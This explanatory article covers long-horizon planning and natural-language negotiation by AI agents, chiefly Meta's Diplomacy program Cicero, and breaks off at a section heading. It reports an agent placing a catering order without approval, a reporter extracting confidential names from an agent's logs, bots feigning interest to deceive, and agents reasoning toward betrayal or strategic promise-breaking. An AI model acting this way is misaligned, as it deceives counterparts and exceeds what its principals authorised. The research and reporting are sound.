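# Long-horizon planning and natural-language negotiation by AI agents that deal with people

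## What does it mean for an AI system to plan far ahead and to negotiate?

Long-horizon planning means choosing actions now for results that arrive many steps later. Natural-language negotiation means reaching agreements with people by talking or writing in ordinary words. For most of the history of artificial intelligence, these abilities belonged to separate programs, such as chess programs that planned ahead and chatbots that held conversations but had few goals. In 2022 Meta combined the two in Cicero, a program that plays Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players bargain in private before they all move at once. Developers have since given tools, memory and email accounts to language models, the text-trained systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, and people now use these models for jobs that require both abilities.

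Organising an event takes both long-range planning and negotiation. Suppose somebody asks an AI system to put on a public reading for 100 people in three months' time. It has to book a room and persuade a caterer to come at a price the organiser can pay. In week ten, it also has to keep a promise it made to the caterer in week two, such as the use of a kitchen. AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* describes a similar case, in which four agents, running on models from the first half of 2025, set out to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. The agents emailed venues for weeks, and in the end 23 people gathered in a San Francisco park.

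### Agent, reward, policy

Researchers use the word "agent" for a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, observes what happens and chooses again. Its environment is everything it acts on, which here means the venue, the caterer and the calendar. The state is the situation at a given moment, and the agent's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. If the venue has not answered for four days, the policy might give a 70% chance of sending a reminder and a 30% chance of writing to another venue.

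In reinforcement learning, the agent learns its policy by trial and error. After each action it receives a numerical reward, and training shifts the policy towards actions that increase the total reward. Choosing the reward is difficult. An agent rewarded for every booking may book three rooms when it needs only one, while an agent rewarded only for a full room on the night gets no feedback for three months. Many agents therefore also learn a value function, which estimates how much reward they can still expect from a given situation. A signed contract with the venue brings no reward but has a high value, because it makes a full room more likely.

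The standard mathematics assumes that the state contains everything about the past that matters for the future, which here includes the promise about the kitchen. If the agent's notes leave the promise out, or the correspondence grows too long for the model to take in at once, the state no longer contains the promise, and the agent cannot reliably keep it under any policy, however far-sighted.

### How far ahead an agent looks

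Reinforcement learning puts a number on far-sightedness. The agent tries to maximise a sum of future rewards in which each further step of delay shrinks a reward's weight by the same factor:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + γ³R₄ + …

R₁ is the reward that follows the next action, R₂ is the one after that, and the discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. The primer *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that an agent is short-sighted when γ is near zero and counts later rewards almost as much as immediate ones when γ is near one. Discounting is also mathematically convenient because even an endless sum stays finite if γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded.

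The planning horizon is how far into the future consequences still affect what the agent chooses now. A rule of thumb sets it at 1/(1−γ) steps, where γ is the discount factor. This is the sum of the weights 1 + γ + γ² + …, so γ = 0.9 gives about 10 steps, 0.99 about 100 and 0.999 about 1,000. Rewards beyond that point still count, since a reward 100 steps away keeps 37% of its weight when γ is 0.99. *AIXIjs* (2017), which documents a software demonstration of general reinforcement learners, uses a stricter definition: the number of steps needed to cover a chosen share of the total weight. At γ = 0.99, covering 95% takes about 300 steps, and 99% about 460.

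The designer also decides what counts as a step. With γ = 0.99, the event agent has a horizon of 100 minutes if it takes one step a minute, but 100 days, which is past the date of the event, if it takes one step a day.

*Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) gives two small decision problems in which changing γ alone can reverse an agent's choice. In the first, the agent can take 10 points at once or pursue a distant jackpot with a discounted value of 200γ⁴. At γ = 0.4 the jackpot is worth about 5, so the agent takes the 10. At γ = 0.9 it is worth 131, so the agent pursues it. In the second problem, one branch again pays 10 at once, while the other pays nothing, then 50, then takes the 50 away. A very short-sighted agent takes the 10 because even the 50 is too far off to matter. An agent with γ = 0.5 chooses the other branch because it gives the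 gain more weight than the loss that follows. At γ = 0.9 the loss weighs nearly as much as the gain, so the agent takes the 10 again. Promising the caterer a kitchen that does not exist is similar to the losing branch, since it brings a signature next week and a furious caterer the week after. Looking further ahead favours honesty here, but only because the caterer's anger lowers the agent's reward.

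A longer horizon is not always better. When Samiei and colleagues had agents gather items scattered over a grid, the best horizon was about 16 steps when the items were bunched together and 32 when they were spread out. In a task where a large prize expired after a time limit, it was 128. Unlike the agents in these toy worlds, the event agent is a language model, and a user cannot look up its discount factor, γ. The user has to infer whether it looks far ahead from its behaviour, by checking whether a more distant consequence still changes what it does.

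### Three things that "long" can mean

People use "long-horizon" to describe three largely unrelated properties of an agent. The planning horizon is how far ahead the agent considers the consequences of a choice. The time horizon, published by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, is the length of task that an agent has a given chance of finishing, usually 50%. Task length here is the time a skilled person would need to do the work. Running time is how long the agent works without a person stepping in.

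Readers often confuse an agent's time horizon with how long the agent works, so METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the difference. The time horizon measures how hard a task is, and agents typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. METR (2026), in a note on the measure's limits, describes it as the amount of serial human labour that an AI can replace with a 50% success rate. Anthropic has drawn the same distinction for its coding agent, Claude Code, in a passage that the newsletter Latent Space quotes. When METR's figure was about five hours, the median Claude Code turn, the stretch of work between a user's message and the agent's stopping, lasted around 45 seconds.

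A program can also run for a long time without doing long tasks or planning far ahead. It might answer questions about the reading day and night for three months, but each answer would take a person only a minute, and none requires looking past the next message. An email that commits the organiser to a venue takes seconds to write, yet it may depend on a forecast for the whole three months.

Calendar time further complicates what counts as long-horizon. AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, the timeline entry for the San Francisco event, lists the effort as taking 33 days and 48 agent hours, which is consistent with agents running for two hours each weekday. *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (2026), a guide for software engineers, uses "long-horizon" in the calendar sense, for tasks that take days or weeks and involve waiting for people.

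A 16-hour time horizon describes an agent's work on self-contained problems, mostly in software. It does not mean that the agent plans 16 hours ahead or that anyone can safely leave it alone for 16 hours. It also does not measure how well the agent negotiates with people, because METR reports that its test suite, as of January 2026, contained no tasks with several turns of interaction with a human.

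### Bargaining with the caterer

In a negotiation, two or more parties who want partly different things try to agree on terms that each is free to refuse. Each has a reservation price, the worst price at which it would still rather deal than walk away. If the caterer will not work for less than $40 a head and the organiser will not pay more than $70, any price in between leaves both better off than no deal. The $30 a head between the limits is the surplus, and the price determines how it is divided. At $50, the caterer gains $10 and the organiser $20. The organiser is the agent's principal, the person or organisation it acts for. An agent that quickly agrees to $69 has made a deal but secured only $1 of the $30 surplus for its principal.

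When the parties divide a fixed surplus, one gains only what the other loses, but they can also enlarge the surplus. Suppose that moving the reading from Saturday to Thursday would save the caterer $12 a head in weekend wages and inconvenience the organiser by only $2 a head. The caterer's limit drops to $28, the organiser's to $68, and the surplus grows to $40. At a price of $46, the caterer gains $18 and the organiser $22, so both do better than they did at $50 on Saturday. To find such a trade, somebody has to ask about wages and weekends. This is one reason language helps, since the parties can't raise these subjects by exchanging only price offers.

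Reservation prices also depend on what else is available. If the agent spends a morning getting a $55 quote for the same menu from a second caterer, the organiser's limit with the first falls from $70 to $55. Planning, rather than clever phrasing, changed what the negotiation could achieve. With the San Francisco agents, poor planning undermined the negotiation. OpenAI's o3 had made up a budget, and another agent was already negotiating with a venue by email when it learned that the place cost $7,500. The agents had no money, so they were negotiating without a real spending limit.

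Each side usually hides its limit, and most of what the parties tell each other is not binding. The caterer can write, without penalty, that anything under $60 is impossible, whether or not that is true. Economists call such messages cheap talk. Cheap talk is believable where the parties' interests coincide, as on which entrance the van should use, because nobody gains by lying. On price, a listener has reason to doubt it. Bluffing is also risky, because a caterer who holds out for $75 loses the whole surplus.

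A promise without a contract is also cheap talk, and whether an agent keeps it can depend on how far ahead the agent plans. Suppose breaking the promise gains the agent 30 today but loses it 2, through worse terms, at every later dealing with the caterer. The discounted loss is 2γ/(1−γ), which is 18 at γ = 0.9, so the agent does better to break the promise, but 198 at γ = 0.99, so it does better to keep it. The far-sighted agent keeps its word without any commitment to honesty, and it loses this reason to do so if the caterer never finds out or if there are no later dealings. An agent that looks far enough ahead might even keep many small promises so that the caterer will trust a large one that it means to break.

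### What makes a system more of an agent

Event software ranges from programs that act only when a person clicks to programs that can book a venue from a one-sentence request. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) names four characteristics that tend to increase a system's agency, especially in combination, rather than drawing a line between agents and other programs.

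*Underspecification* is the degree to which the system can reach a goal without being told how, as when it is asked to "put on a reading" rather than given a list of venues and a script for the phone call. *Directness of impact* is the degree to which its actions affect the world with no human in between. Kevin Griffin, who runs a community conference, writes in *Using AI Bots to Help Run Community Conferences* that he has a bot try out the sponsorship brochure on simulated sponsors. The impact is indirect, because nothing changes until somebody revises the brochure. Semafor's *How I jailbroke an AI agent* reports a much more direct case. Seven agents were organising a networking event in March 2026 under three human overseers, and one agent placed a £1,426 catering order without approval.

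*Goal-directedness* is the degree to which the system acts as if its makers had designed or trained it to achieve a particular quantifiable objective, such as the number of seats filled. *Long-term planning* means making decisions that depend on one another over time, making predictions over a long time horizon, or both. Although this definition uses the phrase "time horizon", it is much closer to the planning horizon than to METR's measure.

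Chan and colleagues do not consider autonomy alone enough for agency. They exclude the many factory robots that run for long periods without an operator, because the robots' actions stay inside the factory and affect only the intended product. Later definitions also treat agency as a matter of degree, but divide it into different components. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, rates a system by the complexity of its goals and of its environment, its adaptability, and how far it can work without supervision. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) instead uses a profile of seven capacities, from representing the environment to acting without outside control.

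Some critics object to calling software an "agent" because the word suggests that the software itself did something, when a company built it and somebody switched it on. They think the word hides those people, along with the often badly paid workers whose labour went into the training data. Chan and colleagues agree with nearly all of this but still defend the term. They separate agency from responsibility. The law can hold an employer liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm, without implying that the employee did not act. They also think the critics' account misdescribes machine learning, because developers do not fully control what a trained system does. They argue that people who rule out machine agency in principle will fail to notice when they are handing over their own agency to machines.

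The reply is sound as a conceptual point, but it leaves open which human should answer for the harm, and that is the harder question when several companies are involved. Shavit and colleagues imagine an assistant that is told to buy ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake and buys a plane ticket to Japan. The model's developer, the company that deployed it, the user and the airline could each have prevented the purchase, and each can blame the others. Shavit and colleagues propose that at least one human or corporate entity should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm that an agent causes. The problem has since reached consumers. In *AI can plan your dream event*, Konsel-Taylor (2026) asks who is responsible for the damage when an agent's booking fails, and wants a human "emergency brake" wherever money is at stake.

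### Why people are the hard part

The list of four characteristics mentions people only as the overseers a system does without. But as evidence of technical progress, Chan and colleagues cite Cicero as the first AI to reach human-level performance in Diplomacy. They count it among systems that can interact with complex environments and with humans to accomplish goals that require long-horizon planning, which is a different problem when humans are involved.

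Unlike a booking calendar, a venue manager has preferences about who books, and may want a quiet crowd, a deposit, or a favour in return. The agent cannot observe these wants, so it must infer them from what the manager writes, which the manager may have slanted to get a better deal. The manager can also refuse or not reply. The San Francisco agents proposed a public library as a free venue and got no answer to their emails. They then decided to telephone, but had no means of doing so until a visitor to their chat offered to make the call. AI Digest concludes that humans are "both a blessing and a curse" for such agents. Some visitors corrected the agents' false beliefs about their budget, while others urged them to look at pictures of cats.

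People also remember how an agent has treated them. A caterer who has caught the agent lying will interpret a $50 offer differently from a caterer the agent has dealt with honestly, whereas a chess position is the same however the players reached it. Each message therefore affects how people respond to later ones, and the agent cannot take it back.

People can trick an agent into revealing information, and agents can deceive people too. The Semafor reporter asked one of the networking event's agents which other journalists it had contacted. It declined, saying the list was confidential, but handed over the names when the reporter asked for the raw logs of its actions. An agent can deceive a caterer, for example, with a single sentence. If it is rewarded only for getting the contract signed, it earns the same reward whether the sentence that gets the signature is true or false.

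## How did Cicero join planning to conversation?

Diplomacy is a board game set in Europe, starting in 1901. Seven players each control a great power, such as France or Turkey, and move its armies and fleets around a map of 75 regions. Thirty-four of the regions are supply centres, and a player who holds 18 of them wins outright. Each turn, a player orders each unit to stay put, move to a neighbouring region, support another unit or, if it is a fleet, carry an army across water. When two units with equal support try to enter the same region, neither gets in. A player therefore makes little progress without support from other players' units, and much of the negotiating is about who will give it.

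Before giving orders, the players talk privately in pairs. They can promise anything, and no rule makes them keep their word. All seven then reveal their orders at the same time, so each player must decide whether to keep a promise before seeing whether an ally has kept theirs.

Cicero's games stopped at the end of 1908. If nobody had won by then, each player's score was proportional to the square of the number of supply centres they held. For example, with final holdings of 10, 8, 6, 5, 3, 2 and 0, the leader gets 42% and the runner-up 27%. The average score among the seven players is always one seventh, or 14.3%.

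### Why practice against itself was not enough

Programs had already reached superhuman strength in chess and Go through self-play, in which an agent improves by playing against copies of itself. In a balanced two-player game where one player wins only what the other loses, self-play with enough computing power is guaranteed to lead to a strategy that will not lose on average, whatever the opponent does, and it requires no information about people.

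The guarantee disappears when players can gain by cooperating, because there are many ways to coordinate and each works only if the partner uses it too. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car at a four-way stop, which has to follow the human convention about who goes first, not one it worked out with copies of itself. Language is an extreme case. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) points out that an agent that learned to communicate only through self-play would almost certainly not end up speaking English.

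Researchers at Facebook, now Meta, had already seen negotiating bots drift away from human language. In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues had pairs of negotiators divide a few books, hats and balls. Each side had its own secret values for the items, worth 10 points in total, and both got nothing if they failed to agree. The researchers trained a network to imitate 5,808 human dialogues, then improved it by reinforcement learning in conversations with a second bot. The drift occurred when both bots kept learning, because the reward depended only on points and any code that both bots could use was as good as English. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, the paper by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues that introduced Cicero, describes the result of such training as uninterpretable, even though the bots did well at the task.

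Lewis and colleagues solved the language problem by freezing the second bot as an imitator of humans and by mixing further training on human dialogues into the reinforcement learning. They also had the bot plan before each turn by generating 10 candidate messages, simulating five ways the conversation might continue after each, and sending the message with the best average result. The improved bot beat the frozen bot by 8.3 points to 4.2, but against people it averaged only 4.6, about the same as plain imitation's 4.7. When it reached a deal, it got better terms, but it reached one in only 57% of its dialogues with people, compared with 77% for plain imitation. The bot tended to repeat the same demand in different words. The simulated partner gave in to this, while people often walked away without a deal. The bots also learned, without being designed to, to feign interest in a worthless item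 so that they could "compromise" by giving it up later.

Self-play can fail with people even when nobody talks. In "no-press" Diplomacy, players communicate only through their moves. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA to play this version entirely by self-play, with no human data. DORA was superhuman in a two-player variant, but in the full game its results depended on the other players. A single agent built on human data did extremely badly among six copies of DORA, and a single DORA also did badly among six agents built on human data. Each kind of agent had learned habits that worked mainly with others of its kind. An expert who later reviewed DORA's games against people, without knowing which program had played them, wrote that it did not seem to "account for vindictiveness over always playing best".

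### An anchor in human play

The obvious alternative is imitation learning, in which a network learns to predict what a human would do in each position and then does that. But Jacob and colleagues note that networks trained this way on games by strong chess and Go players end up weaker than the players they imitate. In a game with conversation, anyone could also steer such an agent by thanking it for agreeing to something it had never agreed to. Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022) demonstrate this weakness in *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*. In one position, an imitation network gave England a 94% chance of shipping an army to Norway. The researchers then added a message in which Russia thanked England for agreeing to send the army to Belgium. England had not agreed to this, but the network now gave Belgium 85%. In human games, people mostly write such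 thanks after a real agreement, so the network had learned to associate the thanks with the move.

Jacob and colleagues combined planning with imitation in an algorithm called piKL. It assumes that each player i wants a high score but also tends to act as people usually do:

Uᵢ = uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − λ · D(πᵢ ‖ τᵢ)

Here πᵢ is the player's policy, π₋ᵢ is everyone else's policies, and uᵢ is the player's expected score. The anchor policy τᵢ (tau) is the imitation network's prediction of what a human would do. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy departs from the anchor. It is the average of the logarithm of π(a)/τ(a) over all actions a, weighted by each action's probability under π. It is zero when the two policies match and grows when the policy favours actions that people rarely take. The number λ (lambda) sets the penalty for each unit of divergence.

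Suppose a player must choose between supporting an ally and betraying it. According to the anchor, people in this position support 80% of the time and betray 20%. Supporting has an expected score of 0.30 and betraying 0.40. A player who copies the anchor has an expected score of 0.32 and no penalty. A player who always betrays has an expected score of 0.40 but a divergence of ln(1/0.2), or 1.61. At λ = 1, the penalty reduces this player's total to −1.21, so copying the anchor is far better. At λ = 0.01, the penalty is only 0.016, so always betraying is better, with a total of 0.384.

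The best policy usually lies somewhere between the two, and piKL moves towards it with this update:

new π(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ)

Q(a) is the expected score of action a given how the other players currently seem likely to play, and ∝ means the results are scaled to add up to 1. In the example, the odds of betrayal start at 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, and the update multiplies them by exp(0.10/λ). At λ = 1, the chance of betrayal rises only from 20% to about 22%. At λ = 0.1 it rises to about 40%, and at λ = 0.01 to almost 100%. In general, if one action's expected score is higher than another's by λ, the update multiplies the odds of choosing it over the other by about 2.7.

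One update is not enough, because the other players' predicted policies are changing too. piKL therefore repeats the calculation for everyone and keeps a running average, in which round t counts for 1/t:

πₜ = ((t − 1)/t) · πₜ₋₁ + (1/t) · new π

Suppose that after the first round the ally looks likely to guard against betrayal, which cuts the value of betraying to 0.25. At λ = 0.1, the second update gives betrayal a 13% chance. Averaging 40% and 13% gives a prediction of about 27%, which the other players' next updates respond to.

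In no-press Diplomacy, piKL predicted human moves as accurately as imitation did while playing much better. In chess, Jacob and colleagues used a different search method that also favoured human-like moves. It raised the accuracy of predicting moves by players rated around 1900 from 53.2% to 54.3%. The gain is small, but it suggests that a program can play better without becoming less human. A model that looks ahead can predict good players better because they look ahead too.

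Bakhtin and colleagues, whose 2022 paper made the point about English, also tested this idea on people. Their agent, Diplodocus, learned no-press Diplomacy by self-play, with piKL keeping the simulated players close to human habits. It modelled the other players as a mixture of types with different values of λ, while its own λ was very low. It therefore predicted fairly human behaviour from others and played mainly for points itself. The researchers entered two versions of Diplodocus, along with DORA and one other program, in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Each game had one program and six humans, who knew that a program was playing but not which player it was.

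The two versions of Diplodocus averaged 27% and 26% and ranked first and third among the 43 participants with at least five games. DORA averaged 13% and ranked 32nd. The standard errors were about four points, so the results do not show that Diplodocus was better than the best humans, as the researchers acknowledge. But the gap between Diplodocus and DORA is too large to be explained by chance. One of the experts who reviewed the games doubted that the top-ranked version's style would work once players could talk, writing that it put little effort into cooperating and "will not hold up in press games".

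### Linking words to moves

For Cicero, Meta obtained 125,261 games from the website webDiplomacy.net. Of these, 40,408 included conversation, with about 12.9 million messages in total. A language model trained on the messages alone would learn to sound like a Diplomacy player, but nothing would connect its messages to the moves Cicero was about to make. The team connected them through "intents". An intent is the set of moves a message is meant to bring about, defined as what the speaker and listener would most likely do if neither wrote anything more after it. Cicero's planner chose the moves, and the language model put them into words. Most of today's language-model agents have no separate planner.

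The human messages came without intents, so the researchers inferred them with a network trained to predict moves from conversations. The moves that players went on to make were not a reliable guide to intent, because a player might have lied or changed plans after a later message. Before training the network, the researchers removed the 5% of turns that looked most deceptive, which they found by calculating how likely somebody was to open the next turn with a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn".

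Brown and colleagues then used the network to label each message. They cut the conversation off just after the message, added two invented lines in which both players said they had entered their orders, and had the network predict the moves that would follow. On 194 messages that the researchers had labelled by hand, the predictions contained the right orders 97% of the time, up from 77% for a basic version. Adding the invented lines raised accuracy from 87% to 93%, and removing the deceptive turns raised it to 97%.

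The dialogue model had 2.7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, which is small by today's standards. After it had learned from internet text, the researchers trained it to predict each human message from the conversation so far, the board, recent orders, the sender's rating and the intent. During games, they set the rating to the top level so the model would write like a strong player. If the intent was for Cicero to enter Bulgaria with the listener's support, the model might write "Could you support me into BUL in return?"

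To test whether intents helped, two expert players who had co-written the paper rated messages for 126 situations, without knowing which model had written each one. When the model was given only the conversation, 76% of its messages fitted Cicero's plan and 62% fitted the board. Adding the board raised these figures to 83% and 84%, and adding intents as well raised them to 93% and 87%. The experts rated 37% of the final model's messages as high quality compared with an average human's, up from 21% for the conversation-only model.

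### From a reply to a move

Bakhtin and colleagues illustrate Cicero's planning with a game in which Cicero, playing France, is fighting England. Both would do better if they stopped. Cicero has just proposed a truce, and its next move depends on England's answer.

For each other player, Cicero first uses an imitation network to estimate what the two of them are likely to do, given the board and their conversation. A player can often choose from more than 10²⁰ combinations of orders, so Cicero keeps only 35 promising ones for each player. It then runs 256 rounds of piKL for the pair with λ values from 0.001 to 0.3, which covers both players who stick closely to what the conversation suggests and those who mostly pursue their own advantage.

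Cicero makes its predictions for one pair of players at a time because the conversations are private. If Cicero is playing Italy and tells Austria that it will move to Venice, it must not predict France's moves as if France knew. While calculating for one pair, Cicero takes the other five players' moves from a faster network that ignores conversation. It then combines the separate predictions by sampling 1,000 sets of moves and giving more weight to those in which the moves fit together as if the players had coordinated in private.

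If England agrees to the truce and offers to leave the English Channel, Cicero predicts an 85% chance that England will retreat. Cicero then pulls back its own fleet and starts moving its armies away from the coast. If England replies that it cannot trust Cicero, Cicero predicts about a 90% chance that England will attack, so it keeps its armies where they are and attacks Edinburgh. In a third version, England agrees to leave only if Cicero moves its armies out of Kiel and Holland. Cicero withdraws the fleet but keeps the armies in place, because the full deal would leave it too exposed. In each case, Cicero estimates what people who write such messages tend to do and whether England would benefit from doing something else, without classifying the message as true or false.

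Cicero then chooses its own orders by picking the action with the highest value of u + λ · ln τ, where λ is just 0.003. In the earlier example, supporting the ally scores 0.299 and betraying it scores 0.395, so Cicero betrays. With that anchor, it would support the ally only if betrayal gained less than about 0.4 percentage points of the game's total score. Even if the conversation had made support 99% likely, a gain of 1.4 points would be enough to make Cicero betray. What Cicero had said therefore affected its own moves mainly when two options were almost equally good. The conversation had much more influence on what it expected other players to do.

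The chosen orders become Cicero's half of the intent for its next message. The other half is a move for the listener. From the moves that the listener might plausibly make and a human might plausibly propose, Cicero picks the one that would help it most. A network trained on the timing of human messages, together with a few fixed rules, determines whether Cicero writes. Cicero recalculates its plan whenever it sends or receives a message, and plays the latest version. A message could therefore match Cicero's plan when it was sent but not by the deadline.

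In one exchange that Meta published, Cicero handled a counter-offer. It was playing Germany and was at war with France, which was also under pressure from Italy. Cicero asked for Munich back and for Holland to be left alone. France agreed to leave Munich if it could have Liverpool and Cicero did not attack London. Cicero accepted, and France promised to withdraw in the autumn. As with moving the caterer's event to a Thursday, the two sides found terms they both preferred to carrying on as before.

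### Catching bad messages

The dialogue model still contradicted itself, discussed impossible moves and sometimes wrote messages that did not fit its intent. In a test game against one of the researchers, Cicero suggested that Italy move to Venice and later objected to the move. Cicero sent an average of 128 messages per game, and one nonsensical message could lose it an ally, so each message had to pass several filters.

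The first filter was a set of 16 classifiers for detecting nonsense. The researchers trained them to tell real human messages from damaged ones, such as messages with a place name swapped or words filled in by a weaker model. In a test on 362 messages labelled by experts, the set caught 83% of the nonsense. In live games, it rejected 53% of the messages it checked.

A second filter looked for messages that contradicted the intent. It compared how likely Cicero's planned move seemed before and after the message and rejected the message if the likelihood dropped too far. The researchers tuned this filter on 1,013 messages, of which 20 were real mismatches. It caught 13 of the 20 (65%, a rough figure given so few cases) but also threw out 24% of the other messages, or nearly 240. About 19 out of every 20 messages it removed were therefore consistent with the intent. An expert who reviewed some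 of the rejected messages found that many were poor or generic rather than clearly contradictory, so removing them did little harm.

The third filter dealt with a drawback of honest intents. If Cicero planned to attack a player, a message based on that plan might reveal the attack. Cicero therefore generated eight messages and estimated how each would change the listener's behaviour. When the differences were large enough to matter, it discarded the three messages that would hurt its plan most. In 62% of comparisons, experts preferred a message that passed this filter to one that failed it. A few simpler checks removed insults, repetition and chatter about things Cicero had no information about, such as time zones.

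It is less clear that the intents and filters won Cicero more points. In Brown and colleagues' simulated games, one Cicero played six imitation agents and averaged 32.0%. It averaged 35.8% without the nonsense filters and 35.5% without intents or any filters. Removing these safeguards let Cicero send more messages, and the imitation agents responded more to the number of friendly messages than to their content. A version that sent about four times as many messages scored 50.4%, while a silent one scored 13.7%. The researchers concluded that imitation agents are a poor test of dialogue. Later experiments with human players examined more directly how much Cicero's messages contributed.

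### Forty games against people

Between 19 August and 13 October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league on webDiplomacy.net. These were "blitz" games, with five minutes of negotiation per turn. Over 72 hours of play, Cicero sent 5,277 messages to 82 opponents. Its mean score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. Among the 19 participants with at least five games, it came second to a person who averaged 35% over 11 games. It also won an eight-game tournament with 21 participants within the league.

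Comparing 25.8% with 12.4% makes the gap look larger than it is. The seven scores in a game always add up to 100%, so Cicero's gains lowered the other six players' average. Cicero scored about 1.8 times the 14.3% that equal players would each receive. This is still a strong result over 40 games, but it applies to fast games in a league of mixed ability. Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that time pressure also helped hide Cicero's mistakes, and they suggest slower games, with longer and more detailed negotiations, as a harder test.

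Nobody told the people in these 40 games that one of the seven players was a program, though the website told its users in general terms that it took part in AI research. The researchers gave two reasons. They wanted to see whether Cicero could pass as human, and they thought that players who knew about it would treat it differently. In an earlier experiment without talk, some players said they had tried to find the program so they could attack it. After the trial, the researchers told all the players and asked for permission to publish their conversations. One player voiced a suspicion in the chat after a game, but no message during the games showed that anyone thought they were dealing with a machine.

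The score therefore shows only how well Cicero negotiated with people who assumed it was human. Lewis and colleagues had likewise told their participants they were bargaining with other people. Neither experiment measured how people bargain with an AI when they know it is one.

### How far ahead Cicero looked

When Cicero compared possible orders, it simulated only one turn. It accounted for later turns through its value function, a network that estimated each player's final score from the resulting board. Cicero could therefore give up a supply centre in spring if the resulting position usually led to a better final score in 1908.

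The value function could not learn enough from human games alone, because the database contained only about 100,000 final results, and a single result is weak evidence of whether a particular position halfway through was good. The researchers therefore generated many more games through self-play, using a version of piKL to keep the players' behaviour close to human habits. After each turn, training moved the estimate for the current position towards the average estimate for the positions that could follow. This spread information about final scores backwards, first to the last turns and then to earlier ones. The training formula Brown and colleagues give contains no discount factor, so a distant final score counted in full. In the terms of the previous section, Cicero's planning horizon on the board was the whole game, even though it simulated just one turn.

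The self-play games contained no conversation, because simulating millions of chats would have taken too much computation. Instead, the researchers used an anchor policy that predicted the moves of all seven players together. In human games, when Germany supports an attack on a region, France is often the attacker, because the two agreed to it privately. A network trained on joint moves can reproduce such cooperation without access to the messages behind it.

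Self-play training clearly improved Cicero's play. When the researchers replaced the value function with one trained only on human games, Cicero's average score against six imitation agents fell from 32.0% to 25.8%. Games against imitation agents are a poor test of dialogue, but only the planning changed in this comparison. Against six copies of the full Cicero, the weakened version scored 8.2%, well below the 14.3% that an equal player would get.

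Cicero looked much less far ahead in its use of conversation. It considered how a message would affect moves in the current turn, but not how it might change Cicero's relationship with another player over the rest of the game, which Bakhtin and colleagues name as a limitation. Its value function took the board and recent orders as input, but not the conversation. Two positions with the same board and recent moves therefore got the same value, whether Cicero's neighbour trusted it or had just caught it in a lie. The agent in the earlier example kept its promise to the caterer because it considered the worse terms it would get in later dealings if it broke its word. Cicero's planner could account for such consequences only where recent moves on the board gave some sign of them.

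Cicero could respond to a loss of trust after it happened. The imitation network took past messages as input, so an angry reply raised its estimate of the chance of an attack, as happened with England. But Cicero did not predict that anger when choosing what to write or whether to break a promise.

Cicero also planned very little of what it said about the future. The planner chose intents only for the current turn, and an imitation network filled in the moves up to the next movement turn by predicting what people would do. In another exchange that Meta published, from the second turn of a game, Cicero, playing Austria, encouraged Italy to attack Turkey. Italy agreed but said it would need help in 1902. Cicero replied, "Of course, happy to do that!", although its planner had not yet worked out any moves for 1902.

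## Did Cicero win by talking, and was it honest?

Cicero outscored people in Meta's 40 games, but the scores do not show how much it gained from its messages rather than its moves, or how often it kept its promises. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran 24 new games between Cicero and people to study both questions in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*. They recorded players' plans before negotiation, their messages, and their final moves.

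### Comparing plans, messages and moves

Suppose Germany plans to send a fleet to the North Sea, but England suggests Sweden and Germany agrees. If the fleet goes to Sweden, Wongkamjan and colleagues count this as successful persuasion by England. If Germany attacks England in Norway instead, they count it as a broken commitment by Germany.

A persuasion attempt generally succeeds when the listener's final orders include an action that the speaker suggested and the listener had not initially planned. A player breaks a commitment when their final orders leave out an action they told another player they would take. Agreeing to another player's proposal also counts as a commitment. People entered their planned moves before each round of talks, and the researchers logged the intents that Cicero's planner produced.

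To compare thousands of messages with moves, the researchers trained a program to translate English into a notation that records who does what to whom. Annotators first labelled 8,878 utterances. About half contained no move, and only 598 spelled one out in full, because players can see the same board and leave out the unit or the place. The program therefore makes many mistakes. Experts checked 4,792 messages and found 28 broken commitments. The detector for broken commitments caught 20 of these but also wrongly flagged 19 other messages, so its precision, the share of flagged messages that were correct, was only 0.51. For persuasion, the precision was 0.81.

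### Twenty wins in 24 games

Each game had two to four people, and copies of Cicero took the other seats. Negotiation lasted ten minutes a turn, twice as long as in Meta's league. The players knew in advance that a program was taking part, and they guessed during play which opponents were human.

Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, but it held 99 of the 168 seats and would have won about 14 games if all players had been equally strong. It also finished with more supply centres on average than people did when playing each of the seven powers. As Austria it averaged 7.9 against their 1.0, and as Italy 4.1 against 3.9.

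To test whether conversation made Cicero stronger, Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 180 games among seven copies of it. In each game, three copies could send messages and four could not. The three wrote ordinary English in 60 games, sent only information about moves in another 60, and sent random messages from old human games in the rest. They gained 0.2 more supply centres with information about moves than with random messages (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 0.9), whereas playing as France rather than Russia was worth 2.8 more.

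This is good evidence that copies of Cicero gain little by talking to each other, but people may react differently. The imitation agents in Meta's simulations, for instance, responded strongly to the sheer number of Cicero's messages. Silence might also have hurt Cicero's results with people. According to VICE's *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie*, Meta found that human players had trouble cooperating with an early version trained on games without conversation. A direct test would limit Cicero's messages to moves and see whether it still beat people. Wongkamjan and colleagues planned five to ten such games, but their paper gives no results.

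### Half as persuasive as people

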